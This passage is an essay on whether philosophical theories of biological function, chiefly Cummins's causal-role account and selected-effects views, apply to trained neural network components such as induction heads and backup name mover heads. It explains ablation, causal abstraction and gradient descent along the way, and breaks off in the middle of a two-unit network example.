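# Functional explanation of neural network components that arose through learning

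## What is a functional explanation, and what did Cummins claim?

A functional explanation appeals to what a part does for the system that contains it. Biologists explain how the body removes waste from the blood by what the kidneys do, and engineers explain how a car moves by what its pistons do. Researchers now explain artificial neural networks in the same way, often by appeal to parts that nobody designed. Training, an automatic process that adjusts the numbers inside a network until it does its task well, produces parts that do recognisable jobs. Such explanations raise the questions of what it means to say that one of these parts has a function, and whether the job it does explains why it is there. Philosophers of biology had argued over the same questions about hearts and kidneys for decades before anyone could ask them about a network.

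We can ask how a heart helps to circulate the blood, and we can ask why it is there. To answer the first question, we describe chambers that contract, valves that stop the blood from flowing back and vessels that carry it round. The second question calls for an explanation of presence, which explains why a part exists in the system, as opposed to how the system works. For a heart, that explanation would have to deal with embryos, inheritance and evolution. People answer both questions with "it pumps blood", and theories of function differ mainly on whether that is a good answer to the second.

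### Assumptions (A) and (B)

In *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) reviewed about two decades of work on functions and found that almost everyone had made two assumptions, which he labelled (A) and (B), without defending either.

Assumption (A) is that scientists ascribe a function to something "to explain the presence of the item." Assumption (B) is that performing a function means having effects on the containing system that contribute to something the system does or help to keep it in some condition. Together, they imply that the heart is present in vertebrates because of its effects on them.

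Cummins's main examples are Carl Hempel, in an essay of 1959, and Ernest Nagel, in a book of 1961. Both held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from premises that include a law. Hempel took "the heartbeat has the function of circulating the blood" to mean that the heartbeat circulates the blood, and that this secures conditions the organism needs to work properly, such as a supply of nutriment. He saw that the presence of the heartbeat does not follow from such a statement as it stands. Nagel gave function statements a stronger reading. He took "the function of chlorophyll is to enable plants to perform photosynthesis" to mean that chlorophyll is necessary for photosynthesis. Since green plants photosynthesise, it follows on this reading that they contain chlorophyll, and the function statement explains its presence.

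Larry Wright's 1973 article is one of the more recent cases on Cummins's list, and it has had the longest influence. By Wright's definition, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, points out that this short formula could work where longer ones had failed because Wright no longer required an explanation to let one deduce what it explains. On the looser view, an explanation need only rule out some alternatives or make them less likely, so one can cite pumping to explain the presence of hearts without proving that nothing else could have pumped. Wright therefore kept the requirement that a function explain presence, but not the theory of explanation that Hempel and Nagel had used to spell it out.

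Cummins rejects (A), a requirement he labeled in order to attack it. He argues that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its being there, and that philosophers were wrong about what functions explain. Citing the heart's pumping explains "the behavior of a containing system", in this case the circulation of the blood. A biologist who wants to explain why the heart is there should look directly to genetics and evolutionary history.

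Cummins is also dissatisfied with (B), for a different reason. A heart moves blood, but it also makes a noise, and the noise contributes to a condition of the body, since it keeps the circulatory system from being silent. A theory based on (B) therefore needs a way to determine which effects count as functions. Hempel's answer was that they are the effects that contribute to "proper working order", but Cummins replies that being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions. The definition then explains the function of the part by the function of the whole, and the same question arises about the whole. The alternative is to specify the relevant condition in advance, such as the survival of the species. That fits much of what biologists say, but Cummins objects that it doesn't explain why they call those particular effects functions, and that it fails in some cases. Suppose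 that flying stopped helping pigeons to maintain their species, perhaps because food was plentiful and predators were few. We would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly, and an anatomist would still want to know how the wings do it.

In his 1975 paper, Cummins uses "selected-effects" for any theory built on (B), because every such theory needs a formula by which the theorist selects, from all of a part's effects, the ones that make up its function. Later philosophers used the phrase for a different view, on which a trait's function is an effect for which natural selection, or a similar process, favoured the trait. This later sense is now standard, and the main books and papers defending that view came out after 1975. Cummins's case against "selected-effects theories" is therefore not, by itself, a case against the later view. He discusses natural selection separately,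 as part of his attack on (A).

### The two main accounts

Philosophers call Cummins's view the causal-role account. On this view, a component's function is the capacity that an adequate analysis cites to explain a capacity of the system containing it. The analysis breaks the system's capacity into simpler ones and shows how their organised exercise produces it. Cummins's plainest example is an assembly line, which can make its product because each station can do a certain task and the tasks follow a certain order. A worker on the line does many things in a day, but his function there is only what the explanation of the line's output has to mention. One can then analyse the simpler capacities in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of colour vision. Three kinds of cone cell in the eye respond differently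 to different wavelengths, and the retina combines their responses and sends a signal to the visual cortex. The chemistry of the pigments in turn explains how each kind of cone responds.

Cummins's formal definition makes functions relative to a chosen capacity of a system and to an analysis of that capacity. A part's effect counts as a function only if an adequate analysis of something the containing system can do has to appeal to it. Cummins adds that talk of functions makes less sense as the organisation of the parts explains less. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, describe the account more broadly, as the view that any causal role a trait plays in a complex system is a function. They object that a neuron's production of heat would then be as much a function as its transmission of signals, but under Cummins's condition the heat counts only if such an analysis has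 to appeal to it. What counts as a function still depends a good deal on the interests of whoever picks the capacity, and critics have objected to this ever since.

The selected-effects account, in the later sense of the term, grew out of Wright's formula. It is one of the etiological accounts, on which a component's function is an effect that helps to explain why the component is there. Wright's version counted too many effects as functions. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, retells a counterexample by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a laboratory hose springs a leak and the escaping gas knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it. The leak is there because it knocks people out, yet nobody thinks that this is its function. Many etiological theorists, among them Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, therefore added the condition that the effect must have been selected for. This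 excludes the leak, which did not win out over other leaks that were worse at knocking out scientists. Pumping blood still counts as a function of the heart, because ancestral animals whose hearts pumped blood left descendants with hearts, but the heart's noise played no such part. Garson thinks that some version of this account is probably the most widely held theory of function among philosophers. One drawback is that a useful new trait has no function at first. Dong and Piccinini give the example of a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a new kind of sugar, which helps at once but has no history of selection.

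Philosophers often expect a theory of function to account for two features of function statements, which Garson sets out at the start of his survey. These statements seem to explain why a thing is there, and they seem to set a standard that the thing can fail to meet, as when a diseased kidney fails to filter the blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) adds that a theory should distinguish functions from accidental uses, such as a nose holding up spectacles, and notes that not everyone accepts these demands.

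The selected-effects account uses history to meet both of Garson's marks. Hearts exist now because past hearts pumped successfully, and a malformed heart that cannot pump still belongs to a line of hearts that selection kept for pumping, so it still has a function that it is failing to perform. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, treats it as a fact of considerable importance that a device may be unable to perform its function. The causal-role account is not meant to meet the first mark, which restates assumption (A), so criticizing Cummins for not meeting it assumes what he disputes. The second mark is harder to dismiss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins rejects it outright and holds that a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood simply lacks the function. Godfrey-Smith thinks a follower of Cummins need not go that far, since one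 can call a heart defective when it cannot do what other hearts do and what the explanation of circulation relies on.

More broadly, Godfrey-Smith proposes that there are two concepts of function and that both are sound. For example, a scientist may say that the function of the myelin sheath around some nerve fibres is to make signals travel efficiently over long distances. This may be meant to explain why the myelin is there, or to explain how the brain manages certain complex tasks. Both explanations may be true, but evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other. The same warning applies almost unchanged to neural networks, although one has to know roughly how they work to see where it matters.

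### How a network gets its components

An artificial neural network is in effect a long formula that a computer evaluates. It takes in a list of numbers that represent an image or a piece of text and passes them through a series of layers, each containing many units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. The weights are adjustable but stay fixed while the finished network is in use, whereas the units' output values, called activations, change with every input. A layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A direction in that space corresponds to a particular mixture of units, and researchers sometimes find that such a mixture tracks a property of the input that no single unit tracks.

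The weights start out as random numbers, so an untrained network produces nonsense. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. A language model, for example, receives text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 2.3 if that probability was 0.1, about 0.7 if it was 0.5, and close to zero if it was near 1.

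Gradient descent is training that repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. For a weight w and a loss L the rule is

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss rises as w rises while every other weight stays where it is, and η (the learning rate) is a small number that sets the size of the step. A network with a single weight is enough to show it at work. Let its output be w times the input, and let the loss be the square of the error. With w at 1, an input of 2 and a target of 6, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The derivative comes to −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight moves up to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss has fallen to 5.76. Further steps carry the weight towards 3, where the loss is zero. In a large network the computer does this for all the weights together, on a small batch of examples at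 a time, and repeats it for a great many batches. The rule contains no term for a part of the network or for the job a part might do. It contains weights, and the slope of the loss with respect to each of them.

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture whose characteristic part is the attention head. At each position in the text, a head compares that position with the earlier ones, scores each one, and brings over a blend of information from those with the highest scores. The head's weights determine what it compares and what it brings over. One well-studied kind is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. If a text has mentioned a "grey heron" and the word "grey" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "heron". It commonly relies on another head, in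 an earlier layer, that has marked each position with the token just before it. Parts that work together in this way form a circuit. A component is any part of a trained network that researchers can single out and study, including units, heads, directions in activation space and circuits.

To find out what a component contributes, researchers often use ablation: they remove or disable it and see what changes. For example, they might set an attention head's output to zero, or to its average value, and measure how much worse the network becomes at continuing repeated sequences. Ablation can miss a component's contribution, as Cummins's discussion of organs helps show. The function of a person's left kidney is to eliminate waste from the blood, but a healthy person can lose it and still eliminate waste because the right one suffices. Similarly, removing a head that does real work may make little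 difference if another head can cover for it. However refined the method, ablating a component of a finished network gives evidence about how the network works now, and only indirectly, if at all, about why the component is there.

Engineers choose a network's architecture, including how many layers it has and how many heads each layer has. They also choose the data, the objective (what the loss measures) and the learning rule. They do not choose the final weights, so they do not choose which head, if any, will become an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. An engineer can explain why a layer has sixteen heads by citing a design decision, but cannot explain in the same way why one of them is an induction head. The engineer may well learn that it is one only when somebody analyses the trained network.

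Cummins allowed that one can sometimes explain why a thing is there by giving its function, but only for artifacts and their parts, where the function stands in for somebody's reason. For example, a sundial's pointer is there because someone wanted a shadow to tell the time. A trained network is an artifact and an induction head is part of it, but nobody put the head there for a reason. Nor does the head descend from earlier heads as a heart descends from earlier hearts. But gradient descent adjusted each of the head's weights according to how the change would affect the loss, and copying repeated sequences lowers the loss on ordinary text. The head may therefore be there because of what it does, which is Wright's formula almost word for word. Some heads with recognisable jobs may instead be by-products of something else in training, and not there because of their own contribution. If Cummins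 is right, a head could have its function in both cases.

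## Does Cummins's account apply to the components of a trained network?

A follower of Cummins would look for an induction head's function in an explanation of something the network can do, whether or not the head is there because of what it does. In the last part of his 1975 paper, Cummins describes this kind of explanation by contrasting two ways to explain a capacity.

One way is to bring the capacity under general laws. Some objects rise when released under water, and we can explain this by noting that they are less dense than water and applying the laws of buoyancy and motion, which hold for everything else too. Cummins calls the other way, which he illustrated with the assembly line, the analytical strategy. It also explains how someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, since no step takes special skill. Cummins calls the organisation of the steps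 a program, meaning only that one could write it down as a program or a flow chart.

Talk of functions belongs with the analytical strategy, and his formula (9) states the connection. Slightly reworded, it runs:

On Cummins's account, the function of a component x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, if and only if (i) x can φ in s, and (ii) A appropriately and adequately accounts for s's capacity to ψ, partly by citing x's capacity to φ in s.

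Here s is the system, x is one of its parts, ψ is something the system can do, and φ is something the part can do. Neither condition refers to how x came to be in s. Cummins also sets aside what designers and users intend, partly because he thinks the real function of some systems, including complex computers, may well differ from the intended one.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2026) describes OpenAI's research on a group of units in an image-recognition network that came to detect curves through training. The researchers worked out the algorithm that the units carry out and set about rebuilding it from scratch in a new network. If the trained units and the rebuilt ones make the same contribution to recognising images, formula (9) gives them the same function, although gradient descent produced the first set and engineers designed the second. Cummins thinks that an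 analysis helps us study how a system acquires a capacity, because it divides the question into smaller ones about how each simpler capacity arose and how they came to be organised, but the analysis doesn't answer those questions.

Almost anything a system does can be analysed in some way, so Cummins proposes a way to set trivial analyses aside. He says that how interesting an analysis is as an explanation depends roughly on three things: how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity being explained, how much they differ from it in type, and how complex the organisation connecting them is. The third is tied to the other two because only organisation can account for a large difference between what the parts do and what the whole does. For example, a computer can solve logic problems even though its parts merely store ones and zeros. Cummins's example of a trivial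 analysis is the "circulatory noise" of mammals, which combines the sounds of all the parts, including the heart's throb. The analysis is true, but it only explains a noise by smaller noises, and we lose nothing by refusing to call the throb a function.

Cummins's example of circulatory noise has a parallel in neural networks. Each attention head in a transformer adds a list of numbers to a running total, so we could say that a head's function is to contribute to the total, but this would be true of every head and would explain almost nothing. Cummins admits that his measures don't sharply separate cases like this one from real functions, and says that this may disappoint philosophers but can't be helped.

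### The induction circuit

The induction circuit is a good test because researchers know in detail how it works in small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, and the network has to predict the next token.

1. At B's position, the head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before and copies information about it. The activations at that position now carry both "this is B" and "A came just before".
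2. At the second A, the head in the later layer looks for a position whose activations carry "A came just before". It finds B's position and attends to it.
3. The later head copies the token it has found there, which makes the network more likely to output B.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the circuit needs two layers because B and the second A start out with no information in common. The earlier head has to put something at B's position before the later head can look for it. Accordingly, the researchers who discovered induction heads found them in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it can't be a stored table of which words tend to follow which.

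We can now fill in the slots of formula (9), with the heart for comparison.

| Slot | Heart | Later head (the induction head) | Earlier head |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, the system | the circulatory system | the network | the network |
| ψ, what the system can do | carry food, oxygen and waste round the body | continue a repeated sequence | continue a repeated sequence |
| φ, what the part can do | pump | find a position marked with the current token and copy the token there | mark each position with the token before it |
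| A, the analysis | pump, valves and vessels working together | the three steps above | the three steps above |

Condition (i) requires that the head can do its job, which researchers can test directly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes one test, in which the model receives the same random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on knowledge of English. For each token in the second copy, researchers record how much of the head's attention goes to the token that followed it in the first copy. The head's score, between 0 and 1, is the average over 1,000 such sequences.

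A head can have a capacity that it exercises only in the right circumstances, and the head may spend much of its time doing something else. According to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, induction heads often attend to the first token of the text when the current token hasn't appeared before. This doesn't count against the function, because the capacity applies only to tokens that have appeared before.

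How well the circuit meets condition (ii) depends on how we describe its parts. By Cummins's first two measures, the description in the table explains more than the one people often give, that an induction head's function is to continue repeated sequences. Marking a position is a much simpler job than continuing a sequence, and a different kind of job. The usual description explains little because continuing repeated sequences is very nearly the capacity we wanted to explain. By the third measure, the circuit is a modest case, with two parts that have to work in the right order.

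Olsson and colleagues also propose a much larger function for induction heads. Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The group calls this improvement in-context learning and measures it by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th. They hypothesize that induction heads, including ones that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most of this improvement in models of every size. They call the evidence for this strong and causal in small models made only of attention heads, where they could remove the heads and measure the effect, but medium and correlational in large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares induction heads with a rival candidate, the function-vector head, which carries a compact representation of the task (here "function" has its mathematical sense).

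Both claims are about the same head and differ only in ψ. Formula (9) makes the head's function depend on an adequate analysis. We can be confident that its function is to find and copy, relative to an analysis of repeating sequences, but much less confident that it has the larger role, because we are less sure that the analysis behind that claim is adequate.

### A more recent case

The later paper *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests functional claims of this broader kind in three models, which had to learn to predict artificial sequences from the preceding text alone. Copying whatever followed a token last time works poorly when the token has several possible successors, as "New" does in a text that mentions both New York and New Orleans. The paper claims that induction heads are responsible for the models' success and that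 the heads' attention adapts to the context.

The researchers set the output of every induction head to zero. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). It also fell sharply in the model with 3 billion, but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm, so the number of heads removed does not alone explain the drops.

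Ablation can show that a network uses the information a component carries, whereas simply finding that information in the activations does not. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare looking for information in activations to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Success wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. But a drop in performance after ablation isn't enough to satisfy formula (9). Cutting a radio's power supply silences it but doesn't explain how it picks out a station. The ablation supports the functional claim because researchers already had an account of what induction heads do, and the result fits it.

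The ability that remains in the largest model after its induction heads are ablated is harder to interpret. Another mechanism may have been contributing all along, or other components may have taken over when the heads were ablated. The ablation alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

### Heads that cover for one another

Researchers have seen components take over in this way in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task called indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The model gets about 80 per cent of such sentences right. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to a circuit with three main kinds of head. Duplicate token heads detect that John has already appeared.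 S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") then steer attention away from John, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, other heads began to move the name instead. These backup name movers do not normally move it.

Cummins used the two kidneys to object to Nagel's analysis in terms of necessary conditions. He imagines that scientists had at first known only of the left one. On Nagel's analysis, everything they said about its function would have been false, just because the body contained a second kidney. Anyone who judges a head's function by ablation alone faces the same problem if the network contains a backup. Formula (9) avoids this problem because an analysis can cite the name movers whether or not something else could replace them.

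The comparison fits the name movers better than their backups. Both kidneys filter blood all the time, so an explanation of how an intact body removes waste has to mention both. A backup head is more like a spare pump that starts when the main one fails. It meets condition (i), since it can move the name in the right circumstances. Whether it meets condition (ii) depends on ψ. An explanation of how the undamaged network completes the sentence doesn't need to mention a head that isn't moving the name, but an explanation of how the network still completes it without its name movers has to mention the backups. The backup therefore has a function relative only to the second capacity. That seems right, although the network may never exercise that capacity until a researcher starts removing heads.

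The functions of other heads in the circuit also depend on the capacity we choose. Cummins notes that on an assembly line with several products, something a worker does may be irrelevant to one product and be his function with respect to another. In this circuit, GPT-2 small's induction heads do the work of duplicate token heads, and their relevant contribution is to register John's earlier appearance. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which counteract the name movers and make the model less confident of its answer. They have no function relative to picking out the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model to hedge, so that it avoids a very high loss when it is wrong. If so, they have a function relative to hedging, but we can't attribute it to them until we have an adequate analysis of how the model hedges.

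### When several analyses fit

Making functions relative to a capacity is harmless if each capacity has one correct analysis that researchers can find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that even tiny networks have many candidate analyses. They trained a network with two internal layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They then tested every sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. On average, they found about 536 consistent ways to read the units of each of these sub-networks as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in all.

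They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for parts of the network that responded to interventions as the algorithm's steps should. They tried only two algorithms on this network but found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the internal layers from two units to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The numbers fell when a network had to compute up to four gates at once, which suggests that networks with more to compute allow fewer rival readings. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

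If either of two sub-networks can compute XOR alone, the network may simply have two XOR circuits, as a body has two kidneys, and an analysis can cite both. Rival interpretations of a single circuit are a harder problem. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count everything above 0 as "on", it is an OR gate, and if we count only 2 as "on", it is an AND gate. The best description here is that the unit adds. A richer vocabulary than logic gates would settle some other cases in the same way, but it isn't guaranteed to settle all of them.

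Formula (9) seems to allow the unit to be an OR gate relative to one analysis and an AND gate relative to another. But the two analyses disagree about how the network works, so if we accepted both, we could no longer learn this from function statements. It is better to reject an analysis as inadequate if it gets the workings wrong. However, Cummins says little in 1975 about what makes an analysis adequate, and his three measures don't help here. All the readings explain XOR by gates of the same simple kind, so they come out about equal on the first two measures. If anything, the most convoluted reading does best on the third. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest or sparsest candidate instead doesn't single one out either.

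The measures fail because Cummins designed them to assess how much an analysis would explain if it were true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, look instead for signs that an explanation is true. Their work was prompted in part by two research groups whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other. The signs they consider most useful for choosing between explanations include simplicity, success in predicting data unavailable when the explanation was made, and being hard to vary, which means that any small change would worsen the balance between accuracy and complexity. A follower of Cummins can adopt all of these as tests of adequacy without changing formula (9).

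A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), goes further and argues that a network has one underlying explanation, made up of its own internal computations. On this view, a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer. If this is right, many of the rival readings would be wrong, even those that predict every output. But someone still has to decide what counts as a match, and one result shows how much depends on that decision.

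Causal abstraction is a widely used way of testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for the John and Mary task first records the order in which the names occur and then uses that order to choose the answer. The researcher picks out the part of the activations that is supposed to hold the order, replaces its value with the value from a different sentence, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Finding that part requires a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Most work uses linear maps, which amount to looking for directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear.

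Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed the restriction. They proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, some map matches the two. The assumptions include that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. A sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output, and set new activations that make the network produce that output. In experiments on the John and Mary task, such maps passed the test perfectly even on untrained language models with random weights.

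Formula (9) excludes the random networks, because they can't do the task and so have no capacity to ψ for an analysis to explain. The theorem is about networks that can do the task, and Cummins's first measure helps with those. If it takes a separate network of eight layers to find "the order of the names" in the activations, then holding the order in that form is hardly a simple capacity, and the explanation gains little by appealing to it. One might also doubt that condition (i) is met, since much of the computation happens in the map, which is not part of s. Neither reply includes a limit on how complex a map may be. Allowing only linear maps would be a clear rule, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and the rule would miss any component that works that way.

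Testing an interpretation at different stages of training offers a partial check on it. Sutter and colleagues followed a model with 410 million parameters, which began to acquire the ability at about step 3,000. The eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began, so its success is no evidence of what the model had learned. The linear map improved roughly as the model did and came close to a perfect match only at the end. An interpretation is a better guide to a component's function if it fails before the network has the capacity and succeeds afterward than if it succeeds throughout.

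## Can what a component does explain why it is there?

On Cummins's account, an induction head's function doesn't depend on how the head came to be there. But his case against (A) rests on a stronger claim, that what a natural structure does is causally irrelevant to its presence. He argued for this using hearts, chlorophyll and an organelle in single-celled organisms, and his argument relies on facts about how organisms inherit their parts. Neural networks get their parts differently, so each step of the argument needs to be checked again for them.

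### The argument against (A)

Saying only that hearts circulate the blood does not explain why vertebrates have hearts and not something else that does the same job. Artificial pumps can do it, and surgeons have kept vertebrates alive with them. Cummins calls such alternatives functional equivalents. He does not think this problem is serious in itself, but it is fatal to Hempel's and Nagel's versions of (A), which require us to deduce that the heart is there. From the fact that blood circulates, we can deduce at most that the body contains some kind of circulator.

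He thinks a worse problem would remain even if the deduction worked. We can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that high or why it is there. To explain why a natural structure is there, we have to cite what caused it to appear, and a heart's pumping did not cause that heart to appear.

Cummins suspects that philosophers overlooked this because a similar-looking inference is good. If a plant is photosynthesising, we can infer that it contains chlorophyll, since our best explanation of photosynthesis involves chlorophyll. That gives us a reason to believe the chlorophyll is there, but it doesn't explain how it got there. Similarly, seeing a language model continue a repeated sequence of random tokens gives us some reason to expect that the model contains induction heads, but it doesn't explain how they got there.

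Cummins argues that natural selection does not make a structure's function the cause of its presence. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small sac in single-celled organisms called protozoans. In fresh water, a protozoan takes in more water than it can hold, and the vacuole expels the excess before the cell bursts. Some marine protozoans also have the vacuole, although they have the opposite problem. The vacuole's function therefore differs between the two groups, but the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same. Cummins concludes that the processes that put vacuoles in protozoans are "totally insensitive to what that structure does."

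Cummins says those processes depend on a genetic plan. An organism has a vacuole if the plan it inherited specifies one. Mutations alter plans, and an organism that inherits an altered plan develops the altered structure whether it helps or harms the organism. If the structure helps, more organisms may come to have the plan, but their success does not change any organism's plan. As Cummins puts it, "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set." Trimming may explain why protozoans with vacuoles still exist, but he denies that it explains why they have them. For the same reason, he objects to calling natural selection negative feedback if that means the success of organisms can affect the characteristics they inherit.

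The vacuole is a weaker example than it looks. If marine protozoans inherited it from freshwater ancestors, a single explanation covers both groups, and that explanation can still cite the fact that vacuoles expelled water from those ancestors. But the argument about the genetic plan, which is the focus of most of the later debate, does not depend on this example.

### Types and individuals

McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, agrees with Cummins that the main purpose of functional analysis is to explain what a system can do. But he thinks Cummins generalises wrongly from the trivial truth that a heart's pumping did not bring that same heart into existence. The pumping of earlier hearts helped to pass on the plan from which this one grew, so what structures of a type did in the past can help to explain why a new instance of the type exists. On this view, functions influence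 which plans are still around, though not which mutations occur.

McClamrock doesn't expect a part's function to explain everything about it. His car's carburettor has a screw for adjusting the engine's idle speed. That function explains why there is a screw in that position, but not how many threads per inch it has, which was up to the supplier.

Philosophers have long disputed whether this reply applies to individual organisms, in a debate that began with Elliott Sober and Karen Neander. Sober holds that selection may explain why most humans have opposable thumbs, but not why any particular human has them. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, reconstructs Sober's argument from a small family tree. One organism has a favoured trait, G, and leaves two offspring that inherit it. Another has the rival trait, B, and leaves none. Selection explains why the first organism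 had more offspring than the second. But if selection had favoured B instead, the two offspring would either still have had G or not have existed. Because no change in selection alone would have given them B, Sober infers that selection doesn't explain why they have G rather than B. He compares this to a diner whose sweet tooth explains why he has dessert in front of him, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

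Neander replied that selection is cumulative. By spreading one useful change through a population, selection makes the next useful change more likely to occur in an organism that already has the first, so it helps create complex traits as well as spread them. Other critics questioned Sober's need to assume that an organism could not have had different parents.

Birch grants Sober that assumption but objects to his test, which counts selection as explaining an individual's trait only if different selection would have given that same individual the other trait. Suppose a dark moth's parents both carried the gene variant for dark colouring, and selection against pale moths was so strong that pale parents would have died before they could breed. If its parents had carried the pale variant, this moth would not have been pale, because it would not have existed. By Sober's test, the parents' genes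 are then irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd.

Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. To explain why one outcome occurred rather than another, we describe the most plausible way the other could have come about, and whatever would have had to be different is part of the explanation. For an insect that looks like a stick to have looked like a leaf instead, its ancestors would have had to face different selection pressures, so selection helps to explain why this insect looks like a stick.

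The two sides may partly be answering different questions. In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng says that one side wants to explain the whole fact that an organism has a trait, while the other wants to explain only a particular contrast within that fact. Cheng accepts both questions as legitimate, but argues that the negative answer does not hold in every case, because organisms can, for example, acquire genes from others they are not descended from.

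Cummins still denied in *Neo-teleology* (2002) that a trait's function explains its presence. Birch (2009), in *Teleological Explanation*, reports one of Cummins's later arguments, that complex traits such as eyes were never selected as wholes. On this argument, selection acted on many small changes to existing structures, and no sighted primate was ever born into a sightless population that its descendants then replaced. Birch replies that selection can at least explain why hearts pump efficiently rather than inefficiently, even if animals with hearts never competed with animals without them.

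McClamrock and Birch seem right that Cummins overstated his case, since past pumping is among the causes of present hearts. But the pumping that helps explain why a heart exists was always done by other hearts. McClamrock adds in an aside that when an organism learns or is trained, what a structure does might change that same structure more directly. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe the kind of case that the philosopher Fred Dretske had in mind. A rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. At first, none of the rat's brain states that register the light make it press the lever. After enough rewarded presses, one of them does, and the whole change happens within one rat.

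### How a component's effects change its weights

A network in training is more like the rat than the protozoan. Its weights correspond roughly to the genetic plan, because they determine which components the network has and what each can do. Cummins's argument carries over only if the process that sets the weights is insensitive to what the components do. Gradient descent subtracts η × ∂L/∂w from each weight, so whether it is insensitive in this way depends on what determines that derivative.

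Take a weight w on the connection from one unit to another. If the sending unit has activation a, the connection adds w × a to the receiving unit's sum, which we can call z. Raising w by a small amount raises z by a times that amount, so

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂z × a

Now let δ stand for −∂L/∂z, which measures how fast the loss would fall if z rose. This is the receiving unit's error signal, and with it the rule becomes

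new w = old w + η × δ × a

Each weight therefore changes in proportion to the receiving unit's error signal times the sending unit's activation, a. If the sending unit is inactive on an example (a = 0), that example does not change the weight.

For the network's output, the error signal comes from the gap between output and target. For a unit further back, the computer multiplies the error signal of each unit that this one feeds by the weight on the connection between them, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of the unit's own rule. Engineers call this procedure backpropagation because it works backwards through the layers. The weights coming into a unit change according to how the unit's output affects everything after it. If a small change in that output would make no difference to the loss, the error signal is zero and those weights stay as they are.

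Training differs from the protozoan case as Cummins describes it. A vacuole that expels water has no effect on the genes that specify it, whereas a unit's effect on the output at one step of training helps to determine its own weights at the next. The effect on the output comes before the weights it helps to determine, so no effect precedes its cause. Training is also negative feedback in the sense that Cummins denied to natural selection, because an error in the output changes the parts that produced it in a way that tends to reduce the error.

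Cummins also objected to Wright that if there is a sense of "because" in which the heart is there because it pumps blood, that sense needs analysis as much as "function" does. We can give that analysis for a trained component, since the update rule specifies how the component's effects on the loss change its weights.

### Two units and one job

A network with only two units between input and output is enough to show how this works, and where functional equivalents come in. Unit 1 multiplies the input x by a weight u₁, and the output multiplies the result by v₁. Unit 2 does the same with u₂ and v₂. The network's output is the sum of the two contributions:

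output = u₁v₁x + u₂v₂x

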